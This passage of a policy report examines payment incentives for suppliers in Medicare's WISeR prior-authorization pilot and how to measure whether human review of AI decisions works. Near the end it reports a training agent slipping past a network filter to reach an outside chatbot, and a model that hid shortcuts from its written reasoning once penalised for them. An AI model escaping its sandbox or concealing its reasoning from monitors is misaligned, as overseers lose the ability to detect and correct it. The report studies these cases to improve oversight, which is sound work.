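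The penalty depends heavily on q. If doctors get only 15 percent of wrongful refusals overturned, the penalty rises to $2,490. At 60 percent it falls to $240, and above 88 percent CMS needs no penalty. WISeR's q isn't public. In the inspector general's nursing-facility data, patients and providers appealed only 18 percent of refusals, but resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so q could well be higher in WISeR.

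The supplier also has to pay a clinician to confirm each refusal. At $150 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $50, which cuts the average gain to $247 and the necessary penalty to about $820. The clinician would have to spend almost two hours on the file to eliminate the gain. For treatments with a benchmark below about $430, the clinician and the resubmissions cost more than the expected fee, so an auditor looking for wrongful refusals should start with the expensive procedures.

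The quality multiplier changes less than its name suggests. CMS scores each supplier out of 100 every quarter:

| Quality score | Share of the fee the supplier keeps | Fee in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | 100% | $450 |
| 60–84 | 95% | $427.50 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $405 |

With the lowest multiplier and the clinician's $50, a wrongful refusal still earns $215.50 on average, and the necessary penalty is about $720. These figures understate the multiplier's effect, because a low score reduces the fee for every refusal, including correct ones. A supplier with 1,000 correct refusals in a quarter loses $45,000 when its multiplier drops from 100 to 90 percent, and it needs about 209 wrongful refusals to earn that back. So the multiplier can deter a moderate number of wrongful refusals, but not a very large number.

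The formula also has the threshold effect that weakened the English ambulance targets. A supplier that scores 85 has good reason to be careful, because losing one point would cut its income by 5 percent, but one that scores 59 could fall to zero without losing any more money.

### How well the safeguards work

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the formula by citing clinician review, unlimited resubmissions, appeals and regular audits. Each safeguard helps, but some depend on the supplier's own judgement.

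Clinician review seems to change decisions. A Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas, reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), found that 62 percent were approved initially and 84 percent after human review. If that is right, reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first. But the clinicians work for the supplier, and CMS's guide sets no minimum review time, so a supplier could meet the rule with reviews as brief as Cigna's 1.2 seconds.

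CMS argues that unlimited resubmissions encourage suppliers to decide correctly the first time, because suppliers pay for every extra review and can earn only one fee per patient and treatment. But at $60 per review, a doctor would have to resubmit the same request eight times before the extra reviews cost the supplier more than the $450 fee, and few doctors have time for that. Doctors can also ask to discuss a resubmission with one of the supplier's clinicians, which would cost the supplier more.

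The larger problem is that the supplier decides the resubmissions itself. It gives up $450 for each one it approves. If CMS added the $990 penalty, each approval would cost the supplier $1,440, so a penalty meant to prevent wrongful refusals would give the supplier a reason to repeat them. The calculation works only if somebody else decides whether the first refusal was wrong.

Medicare's appeals process gives the decision to someone other than the supplier, but a doctor can't appeal a prior refusal until they have provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. If the appeal succeeds, CMS takes back the supplier's fee. If a patient goes without treatment because the doctor won't risk going unpaid, there is no claim to appeal.

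The guide's 120-day limit creates another gap. An approval cancels the earlier fee only if the doctor resubmits within that time. CMS treats a later request as new for payment purposes, so a supplier could approve it and still keep the fee for the earlier refusal. The guide also seems to allow a second fee if the supplier refuses again, which is hard to reconcile with CMS's promise of one payment per patient. CMS could close this gap with a rule that any later approval cancels the fee unless the patient's condition has changed.

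A planned exemption gives suppliers mixed incentives. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent approved can skip prior authorization for a year or more, and their requests then earn the supplier no fees. Suppose a doctor has submitted 20 requests and the supplier has refused two. One more refusal would lower the approval rate to 85 percent and keep the doctor subject to prior authorization. The supplier benefits from this if the doctor's requests earn more in fees than they cost to process. If a tenth of them earn $450 each, the average is $45 per request, so a supplier that can process a request for $20 would prefer to keep reviewing them.

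Audits are the most promising safeguard because they can find wrongful refusals that nobody challenges. CMS can also withhold payment from a supplier that performs poorly, or remove it, and losing a contract that could run for six years would matter far more than a 10 percent reduction. That threat is credible only if audits find errors and CMS acts on them. But CMS has a financial reason to be lenient, because Medicare keeps three quarters of the counted saving from a wrongful refusal. Thirty-one House Democrats have asked when CMS will share its first audit and which benchmarks it uses to judge suppliers, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

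### What happened in the first year

The pilot quickly reduced the use of the targeted treatments. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, using electronic health records from the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20 percent.

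Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did, and found no significant change in their use. This makes it likely that prior authorization caused the fall in the targeted services. However, the study's raw figures, reported by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, show that use of the omitted services fell by 2 percent in the pilot states and rose by 5 percent elsewhere, so a small part of the decline in the targeted services might have had another cause.

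The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the effect on other services shrank from 21 to 18 percent. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved. Some patients may also have waited since January for injections they received in the spring, in which case Medicare only delayed part of the spending.

The study can't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. It also can't show whether the fee made suppliers refuse more, because all six work under the same formula and prior authorization would probably reduce use however CMS paid for it. Barnett raised a different concern, that the extra work might bring "relatively little change in who gets care".

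Government records give some idea of how many requests suppliers refused. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for documents and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The pages show that two suppliers refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more than it approved.

In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer reported approving about 80 percent of cases, in a presentation with the Ohio State Medical Association (2026). It had logged 45,000 cases since May and dismissed 22 percent of them for reasons such as a procedure outside the pilot. The 80 percent presumably refers to the cases it decided. The two states' figures cover different months, and their doctors may send different requests. Still, such a large difference under the same formula suggests that the fee alone doesn't determine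 how often a supplier refuses. Independent clinicians could recheck a few hundred refusals from each state to see whether Virtix was too strict or Innovaccer too lenient.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was fully functional. Innovaccer would earn nothing from these approvals, so its decision is also evidence against the simplest account, that suppliers just chase fees. Automatic approvals were probably better for patients than refusals by untested software, but they gave Medicare no protection against waste.

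Many of the documented problems were delays. Suppliers should normally answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. The EFF records include complaints from medical staff about patients who were in severe pain while they waited for an answer. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. Hospitals earn money from these procedures and Cantwell opposes the pilot, so a count from the suppliers' own logs would be better evidence.

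CMS noticed some of these problems early. On 27 October EFF released more than 800 further pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six suppliers between January and March. Hanson describes what CMS found:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
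- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of refusals made CMS question whether it was following the rules.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

Genzeon took responsibility and replied that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said hadn't affected clinical decisions. CMS later ordered Virtix to produce a plan for correcting its failures. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that this action concerned lateness, not the accuracy of the company's AI. The letters show that CMS was supervising its suppliers, but not how many patients missed care they needed.

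The pilot was still running in early December 2026. In July, senators voted along party lines to keep it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had voted a month earlier to cut off its funding, but that spending bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January. A House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot. If it survives, it could expand to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, which a 2025 CMS planning document lists among possible additions. Wrongly refusing one of these could do much more harm than wrongly refusing a back injection.

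### Other ways to pay for reviews

Medicare already pays other reviewers differently. It reimburses its regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain little from refusing a valid claim. But they also gain little from finding waste or working efficiently, and a contractor that bills for its time has no reason to finish sooner.

Medicare's recovery auditors are closer to WISeR's suppliers. They examine claims that Medicare has already paid and keep a percentage of any money it recovers, originally about 9 to 12.5 percent for most claims. They must return their fee if the provider wins an appeal. They also earn a fee for finding underpayments, and WISeR has no equivalent. Overpayments still made up about 96 percent of the money they identified in the 2005 to 2008 trial.

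The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that providers had appealed only 6 percent of the overpayments that recovery auditors identified in 2010 and 2011. Providers won 44 percent of those appeals, so auditors lost their fee in fewer than 3 percent of cases. That could mean most of the findings were correct, or that providers didn't think appealing was worth the trouble. Appeals later became so numerous that in 2014 Medicare offered to settle hospitals' claims for inpatient stays at 68 percent of the disputed amounts. CMS then made auditors wait for their fee until the second stage of appeal and required them to keep their overturn rate at the first stage below 10 percent.

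Those changes are useful precedents for WISeR, but recovery audits are an easier setting because the patient has already had the treatment. A mistake there costs a hospital money, and the hospital has lawyers who can appeal. Under WISeR, a mistake may harm a patient in pain whose doctor has given up on getting the treatment approved.

A flat fee for each decision removes the reward for refusing, but if only refusals need a clinician, a supplier can save $50 by approving a request it should refuse. The contract therefore has to penalize both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. It could include an accuracy bonus that falls with each error an independent audit finds or estimates. If a supplier saves $50 by skipping a proper review, and one skipped review in five leads to an error, each error has to cost it more than $250.

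The table shows what a supplier in the earlier example gains or loses by making the wrong decision instead of the right one. The assumptions are a full quality multiplier, a $50 clinician review for each refusal, and the same 30 percent overturn rate.

| How the buyer pays | Refusing a valid request | Approving an invalid request |
|---|---|---|
| Reimburses costs | $0 | $0 |
| Flat fee per decision | −$68 | +$50 |
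| 25% of the saving, as in WISeR | +$247 | −$400 |
| 10% of the saving, near the recovery auditors' rate | +$58 | −$130 |
| 25% of the saving, with a $990 penalty per overturned refusal | −$50 | −$400 |
| Flat fee, with a bonus that shrinks by $250 per error | −$318 | −$200 |

The last two designs both make the right decision the more profitable one. But the $990 penalty works only if doctors get enough wrongful refusals overturned. If they get only 15 percent overturned, a wrongful refusal earns the supplier $175 even with the penalty. The bonus doesn't depend on doctors complaining, because the auditor picks the cases.

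Suppose a supplier makes 10,000 decisions a year. The buyer draws 400 approvals and 400 refusals at random and pays independent clinicians $50 to recheck each one without seeing the original decision. That costs $40,000, or $4 for every decision the supplier makes. If 10 percent of the sampled refusals are wrong, the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. The buyer applies each sample's error rate to all decisions of that type, then deducts $250 from the supplier's payment for each estimated error.

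A $250,000 bonus would cover 1,000 errors. Any further errors would cost the supplier nothing, so the buyer also needs the right to end the contract. Clinicians will disagree about borderline cases, so the fairest rule is probably to count a decision as wrong only if two of them independently think so.

A supplier on a flat fee earns nothing from savings, so it has less reason to look for new kinds of waste. A buyer may therefore want the contract to pay the supplier a small share of the savings, but the error charge must then be larger. With a 10 percent share, the supplier gains $58 by refusing a valid request, so a $250 deduction would still outweigh the gain. With WISeR's 25 percent share, the gain is $247, so the same deduction would exceed it by only $3 and would be too small for any treatment that costs more than the one in the example.

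CMS could test these terms when the pilot's second three-year period begins in January 2029. Six states are too few to compare payment methods between states, but CMS could randomly assign half of the procedures in each state to a flat fee with an accuracy bonus. Independent clinicians would recheck refusals and approvals in both halves. If suppliers wrongly refused more requests where they earned a share of the savings, CMS would know that the formula was causing the additional refusals. If they also caught more waste there, CMS could weigh that gain against the harm to patients.

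## Measure whether human oversight works

Even when a contract fully funds human review, the review achieves very little if reviewers agree with whatever the software suggests. A finance director who cuts such a team loses only its formal approval. Anyone who wants to protect review from a savings target therefore has to show that reviewers catch mistakes, and much of the research suggests that they often don't.

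### What reviewers catch and miss

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and Green finds that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. He also thinks the policies do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and making it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape blame. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

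In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* that shows how strong automation bias can be. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would at work.

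Discrimination may be even harder for a reviewer to catch, because it is a pattern across many decisions and the reviewer sees them one at a time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals followed advice from a discriminatory AI as readily as advice from one designed to be fair, and that their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore looks for safeguards beyond human checks. One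 such safeguard would be for an auditor to compare approval rates between groups in the system's log, which an individual reviewer can't do.

People don't necessarily improve with practice either. In a Parliament Magazine article arguing that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight, researchers describe an experiment in which people used a poor algorithm over several rounds. The participants didn't learn to disregard its advice, even after an explanation of how it worked.

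The same article notes that oversight sometimes succeeds, for example when drivers take over from an autonomous car in danger. One of the best-documented successes comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made software show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had spoken to the person reporting the concern and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

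Reviewers may therefore do best when they have information the software lacks. A caseworker who sees only a summary and a recommendation has little evidence for judging whether the recommendation is right. This hypothesis is drawn from a few cases, but an office can test it by giving half its reviewers the full file, or a phone call with the claimant, and comparing how many mistakes each half finds.

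Social workers who use AI to transcribe meetings have that extra knowledge because they were in the room. But when the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 of them in 17 English and Scottish councils, it found that the time they spent checking varied widely. It also found no clear agreement about who was responsible for oversight, according to Eichler (2026) in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*. The councils' evaluations prioritised efficiency over the effects on people. Social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the AI's mistakes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. A council that benefits from the time saved while its staff take the blame for errors has little reason to find out how many errors they miss. Measuring that requires a test with known mistakes,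 which the interviews did not provide.

### Eight measures and how people game them

| Measure | Definition | What it shows | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | Cases that a person checked, divided by all cases | How much of the work review reaches | Count batch sign-offs as checks |
| Time per review | Minutes a reviewer spends on a file | Whether there was time for a proper check | Leave files open while doing other work |
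| Override rate | Share of AI outputs that reviewers change | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | Set a quota, or discourage disagreement |
| Overturn rate | Share of challenged decisions reversed on appeal or resubmission | How decisions fare when somebody contests them | Concede strong cases before the hearing |
| Seeded-error catch rate | Share of planted mistakes that reviewers find | How well reviewers spot that kind of mistake | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn the reviewers |
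| Random expert re-review | Share of randomly chosen decisions that independent experts judge wrong | How many errors remain, contested or not | Show the experts the original decision |
| Time to reach a person | Time from first asking for help to speaking to someone who can change the decision | Whether the people affected can get a mistake fixed | Count a transfer or a promised callback |
| Time to stop the system | Time from the first faulty output to the last | How much harm a fault can do | Start the clock at the order to stop |

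The share of cases reviewed and the time per review are easy to collect, and a very low figure, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, is enough to show that oversight is failing. A high figure is much weaker evidence that oversight works, since a reviewer can look at a file for eight minutes and still defer to the software.

The overturn rate can fall even if the office's decisions don't get any better. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people, and 20 of them appeal, along with 20 people who were correctly refused. If the tribunal decides every case properly, it overturns 20 of 40, or 50 percent. Now suppose the office's lawyers concede the 15 strongest appeals before the hearing. The tribunal hears the other 25, overturns five and reports a rate of 20 percent. An auditor shouldn't discourage these concessions, because they get people their money sooner, but should count them as overturned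 decisions. Like the Medicare appeal figures, the rate would still leave out the 80 wrongly refused people who never appealed.

Average waiting times can similarly leave out callers who give up. If 60 of 100 callers reach a caseworker in five minutes and the other 40 hang up after half an hour, the office can report an average wait of five minutes for answered calls. It would be more honest to report that 60 percent of callers reached someone who could change the decision. Test callers with invented claims can check both figures and find out whether the person who answers has the authority to correct anything.

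### Why the override rate misleads

Offices like to quote the override rate as evidence of oversight because the software records it automatically. But it mixes the AI's quality with the reviewers'. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

The table applies this to three invented offices in which reviewers see every case. It assumes that changing a wrong output puts it right.

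| Reviewers | AI error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3% | 100% | 1% | 3.97% | 0.97% |
| Hurried | 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.95% | 2.95% |
| Filling a quota | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4.00% | 8.60% |

Careful reviewers, hurried reviewers and reviewers with a quota all report an override rate of about 4 percent. But the hurried reviewers leave three times as many wrong decisions in place as the careful ones. The reviewers with a quota must change 4 percent of outputs and pick them at random, which makes the service worse than the software alone.

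Setting a target for the override rate would not help, because the right rate depends on e, which the office doesn't know. A falling rate could mean that the supplier has improved the software or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

The rate is still useful as a warning sign. If the office assigns files at random, its reviewers should all disagree with the software about equally often. If one reviewer changes 0.5 percent of outputs while colleagues change 4 percent, it is worth talking to that reviewer, though the colleagues might be the ones making mistakes. A sudden drop in the rate in the month after managers raised everyone's workload is also a good reason to run a proper test.

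### How many decisions to recheck

Random expert re-review is the closest an office can get to the true error rate, and the main question is how many decisions it has to recheck. For an error rate p that the office wants to know to within d either way, with 95 percent confidence, the sample is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

For an expected error rate of 3 percent and a margin of one percentage point, the sample size is n = 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,100 cases. At £15 a recheck, as in the earlier example, that costs roughly £17,000 a year. The sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the office makes, so a small council pays nearly as much as a large department. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample and raises the annual cost to about £67,000.

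Rare disasters need a different calculation. If experts recheck n decisions and find no case of a disaster such as a family wrongly losing its home, the office can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 1,100 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 370, or about 270 families a year in an office that makes 100,000 decisions annually. For errors like these, it makes more sense to check extra cases from among the decisions that could cause them than to enlarge the general sample.

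Experts also make mistakes, which can badly distort the measured error rate when real errors are rare. Suppose 3 percent of decisions are wrong, and an expert misjudges 2 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the correct ones. The expert will report an error rate of 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.9 percent. A bigger sample doesn't correct this. A second expert can remove most of the false alarms by checking every file the first marked as wrong, which costs little because there are only about 50 such files in 1,100.

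The sample should include both decisions the software made alone and decisions people reviewed, and the office should report the two groups separately. The sample is less useful for judging reviewers, because 1,100 decisions with a 3 percent error rate contain only about 33 errors for them to catch or miss. If they caught 80 percent, the margin of error on that figure would be nearly 14 percentage points either way. To measure reviewers properly, the office has to plant additional errors in the decisions they review.

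### Seeded errors in airport security

Airports have used planted errors to test screeners for decades. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener can work a whole career without seeing one, so nobody can judge screeners by the bombs they find. Instead, *threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software displays a message that they missed a threat.

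*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used four months of these results to study how workload affects screeners. When bags came through quickly, screeners missed more threats in longer shifts, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. It didn't appear at quieter times. A benefits office could plot its own catch rate against the number of files each reviewer handles per hour and find the speed at which reviewers start to miss things. It could then base its budget on evidence of how many reviewers it needs, rather than on a manager's guess.

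Planted threats may also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes as the software improves and makes fewer of them. A training exercise in which half the files contain errors would also overstate how well reviewers do in their daily work.

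A good score on projected images doesn't prove that an airport checkpoint works, because the images test only whether someone recognises a threat on a screen. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tested whole checkpoints, including the body searches. According to press reports, they got mock weapons and explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. The US Government Accountability Office also reported in 2016 that some airports hadn't sent their projection results to headquarters as the rules required.

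An office could set up a version for claims as follows.

1. Collect real mistakes from appeals and expert re-reviews, since invented ones tend to be too obvious.
2. Rebuild each mistake in a file with fictional personal details and a recommendation in the AI's usual format.
3. Put the files into the normal queue, together with an equal number of unusual files in which the recommendation is correct.
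4. Block any payment or letter these files would trigger, and tell reviewers straight away whether they were right.

The correct files matter because a reviewer who flags every file catches every error. Reviewers should know that some files are planted, but not which ones.

In the office where reviewers check 20,000 files a year, adding 200 files with planted errors and 200 correct files would increase their workload by 2 percent and cost £6,000, plus the cost of writing the files. If reviewers catch 160 of the 200 errors, their catch rate is 80 percent, give or take about 5.5 points. That is precise enough to judge the team but not individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see only 20 planted errors, so the margin on a score of 80 percent would be about 18 points. A manager who disciplined someone for a bad month would often be punishing bad luck, and would teach the rest of the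 team to spend their effort guessing which files are fake.

Seeded errors also can't test for mistakes that nobody has thought of. Random expert re-review can find those, so an office needs both.

### How quickly people can stop a system

When the software itself is at fault, correcting files one by one isn't enough, and somebody has to switch it off. AI laboratories have recently started to publish how long this takes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes how the company contains its most capable models, reports that its research systems can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this time is measured from "a decision to intervene". According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the halt works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their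 programs. Model output also stops if the control system itself fails.

These are good design choices, but the 35 seconds cover only the last step of three:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt.

An incident two months earlier shows how much the other steps can matter. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so the agent was online for some 162 minutes.

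If that employee had decided at once to stop the run, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the total would have been under 16 minutes. That would have been a large improvement, with nearly all of the remaining time spent noticing the problem. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A laboratory that reports its halt time should also publish its detection time alongside it, preferably measured in drills that the monitoring staff don't know about.

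Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that judged its systems by computing cost per task would see monitoring as an obvious thing to cut, just as a finance director sees reviewers' wages.

In a benefits office, detecting faults matters even more. Suppose a software update from the supplier causes the system to misread a common type of payslip, making one decision in ten wrong. The office makes 400 decisions a day. An administrator can switch the software off in a minute, but if the office learns about the fault from appeals six weeks later, it will already have made 12,000 decisions with the faulty version. If the office spreads the 1,100 expert rechecks over the year, at about 22 a week, it has a 90 percent chance of rechecking at least one of the wrong decisions in the first week, after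 2,000 decisions. Doing all the rechecks in March would estimate the annual error rate just as precisely but might miss the fault for months.

### Keep oversight signals out of training

Some of these measures stop working if engineers use them to train the system. AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring systems at several laboratories check it for signs of trouble. These checks are useful only as long as training doesn't reward the model for leaving things out.

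In one training run, Google accidentally made a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts was also applied to its written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, so anyone relying on its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

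This was a single run, and the figures might be very different for another model. But it shows that an oversight signal can deteriorate while appearing to improve, without anyone intending it. Goodhart's warning about statistical regularities applies almost exactly.

An office could make the same mistake with its reviewers if it trains the AI on their decisions and rewards recommendations that they accept. The override rate will probably fall, but the recommendations may have become more accurate, or the AI may have learned to leave out details that used to make reviewers hesitate. The office can tell which by comparing the error rates that experts find when they recheck files from before and after the training, provided that no one used those rechecks to train the AI. Reviewers' corrections are still valuable training data, and the office can keep using them if it sets aside a random part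 of the files, never trains on them, and judges the system only by those.

### Who should hold the test cases

People can game planted errors and expert rechecks much more easily if they see the cases in advance. A supplier could train its software on them or highlight the relevant line on the reviewer's screen, and reviewers could memorise them. The manager responsible for the savings also has an incentive to favour easy cases. A high catch rate on those would justify giving reviewers less time per file, while a low rate on hard cases would be an argument for hiring more reviewers, which would reduce the savings.

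Airport security provides evidence that it matters who runs the test. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, tested its screeners using people who posed as passengers. In 2015 it had an outside contractor run the same kind of test, and the results indicated that the agency's own tests had probably overstated how well screeners performed, according to a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office. The report doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Screeners may recognise local staff who run a test, and a warning from one colleague is enough to spoil it.

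Someone whose budget and career don't depend on the saving should therefore choose the test cases and run the tests. This could be an internal audit unit that reports to the board or, for a public body, an outside auditor. An auditor who only confirms that the office has a testing policy would be performing the kind of ritual Power describes. The money for testing should also come from outside the budget that the system is supposed to reduce, or it will be among the first things cut.

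Outsiders may not know what a realistic mistake looks like. Former caseworkers can help write the files, and tribunals can point to the errors they see repeatedly. The office should be able to challenge a planted file after the test, because some will be ambiguous and a few will be wrong. If independent experts can't agree on the right answer, the auditor should drop the file from the score.

A small council can't afford all this alone, but councils can pool their test cases. If forty councils with similar systems each contributed five past mistakes a year, with personal details removed, they would have 200 planted errors between them. One supplier may serve many of these councils, and its logs will contain every file its software has processed, so a case that one council used in January may have become training data by June. The auditor should therefore release each case to all forty councils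 in the same week and then retire it.

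## Combine savings and oversight in one rule for keeping, changing or ending a system

An office with an accurate savings figure and a measured error rate still has to decide what to do when a system saves money but makes too many errors, or makes few errors but saves too little. It could combine the two measures in a weighted score, assign a monetary cost to each error, set an error limit that a system must meet before its savings count, or apply a legal duty that holds however much the system saves.

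We can compare these rules using the invented office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, with a third design added to the two it was considering. In design A, the software decides alone. In design B, staff review the least certain fifth of cases. In design C, staff sign off every case within seconds, which adds £1 to the cost of each decision and corrects 200 of the software's 6,000 mistakes.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
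|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per decision | £2 | £5 | £3 |
| Measured saving per year | £1.8 million | £1.5 million | £1.7 million |
| Share of cases reviewed | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions | 6% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Full cost per decision, at £150 an error | £11 | £9.50 | £11.70 |

C has the highest share of cases reviewed, but also the highest full cost. Its sign-offs cost £500 per mistake corrected, compared with £100 for B's reviews.

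### A weighted score

A weighted score turns each measure into points and adds them up, so a buyer can count qualities that have no obvious price. Suppose the office awards one point for each percent saved on the old £2 million cost and one for each percent of cases that staff review, then averages the two. A scores 45, B 47.5 and C 92.5. B can't outscore C under any weights, because C does better on both measures. C also outscores A unless savings get more than 95 percent of the weight.

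The office could replace the share of cases reviewed with the share of decisions that are right. A then scores 92, C 89.6 and B 86. A point of savings is worth £20,000 and a point of accuracy is 1,000 fewer errors, so equal weights value each error at £20, a price nobody in the office chose. B wins only if accuracy gets more than five sixths of the weight, which values each error at more than £100.

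A weighted score therefore sets a price per error without anyone having to state or defend it, and a manager who dislikes the result can change the weights afterwards. An office that uses one should publish the weights, and the pounds per error they imply, before it sees any results.

### A price on each error

To calculate full cost, the office needs each design's error rate and an explicit figure for the average cost of an error. A has the lowest full cost if that figure is below £100, and B does if it is above £100. C never has the lowest full cost, so the office can reject it without agreeing on what an error costs.

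Choosing between A and B takes better evidence. If experts recheck 1,100 decisions from each, the gap between their error rates is probably between 1.3 and 4.7 percentage points. The break-even price could be from about £63 to £236, which includes the office's £150, so that sample wouldn't settle the choice. Rechecking 4,400 from each would narrow the range to between £78 and £140, which would settle the choice in B's favour. The extra rechecks would cost £99,000 once, and the choice is worth £150,000 a year.

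Putting a price on wrong refusals also means that the rule accepts any number of them if a design saves enough money, and the people who gain from the saving are rarely the people who were refused. An office that sets its own price has a reason to set it low, so a finance ministry or tribunal should set it instead. The penalty in a supplier's contract has to be higher than this price to allow for errors nobody challenges.

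### An error limit

Only B meets a limit of 4 percent. If several designs met it, the office could choose among them by savings or full cost. A limit is easy for staff and claimants to understand, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a lost home.

The office needs proof that a design meets the limit, and a small sample can mislead. If the true error rate is 4.5 percent, 1,100 rechecks have about a one in five chance of showing a rate below the 4 percent limit. The rule should therefore require the whole range of likely error rates to be below the limit. A design with a true error rate of 3 percent has about a four in five chance of passing that test with 2,500 rechecks, which would cost £37,500.

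A limit also gives the office no reason to do better than 4 percent. Suppose every review in B is equally productive. The office could cut reviews by a third, save £100,000 and still meet the limit, but 1,000 more people would get a wrong decision, at a cost of £150,000. The price on errors shows that the cut isn't worth making.

The hardest part is choosing the limit on the error rate. The office's caseworkers get 3 percent of decisions wrong. A limit of 2 percent would therefore rule out the staff as well as the software, while 6 percent would allow a system that is wrong twice as often as the people it replaces. One solution is to set the limit relative to the existing service, as medical researchers often do.

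### How a breast-screening trial set its limit

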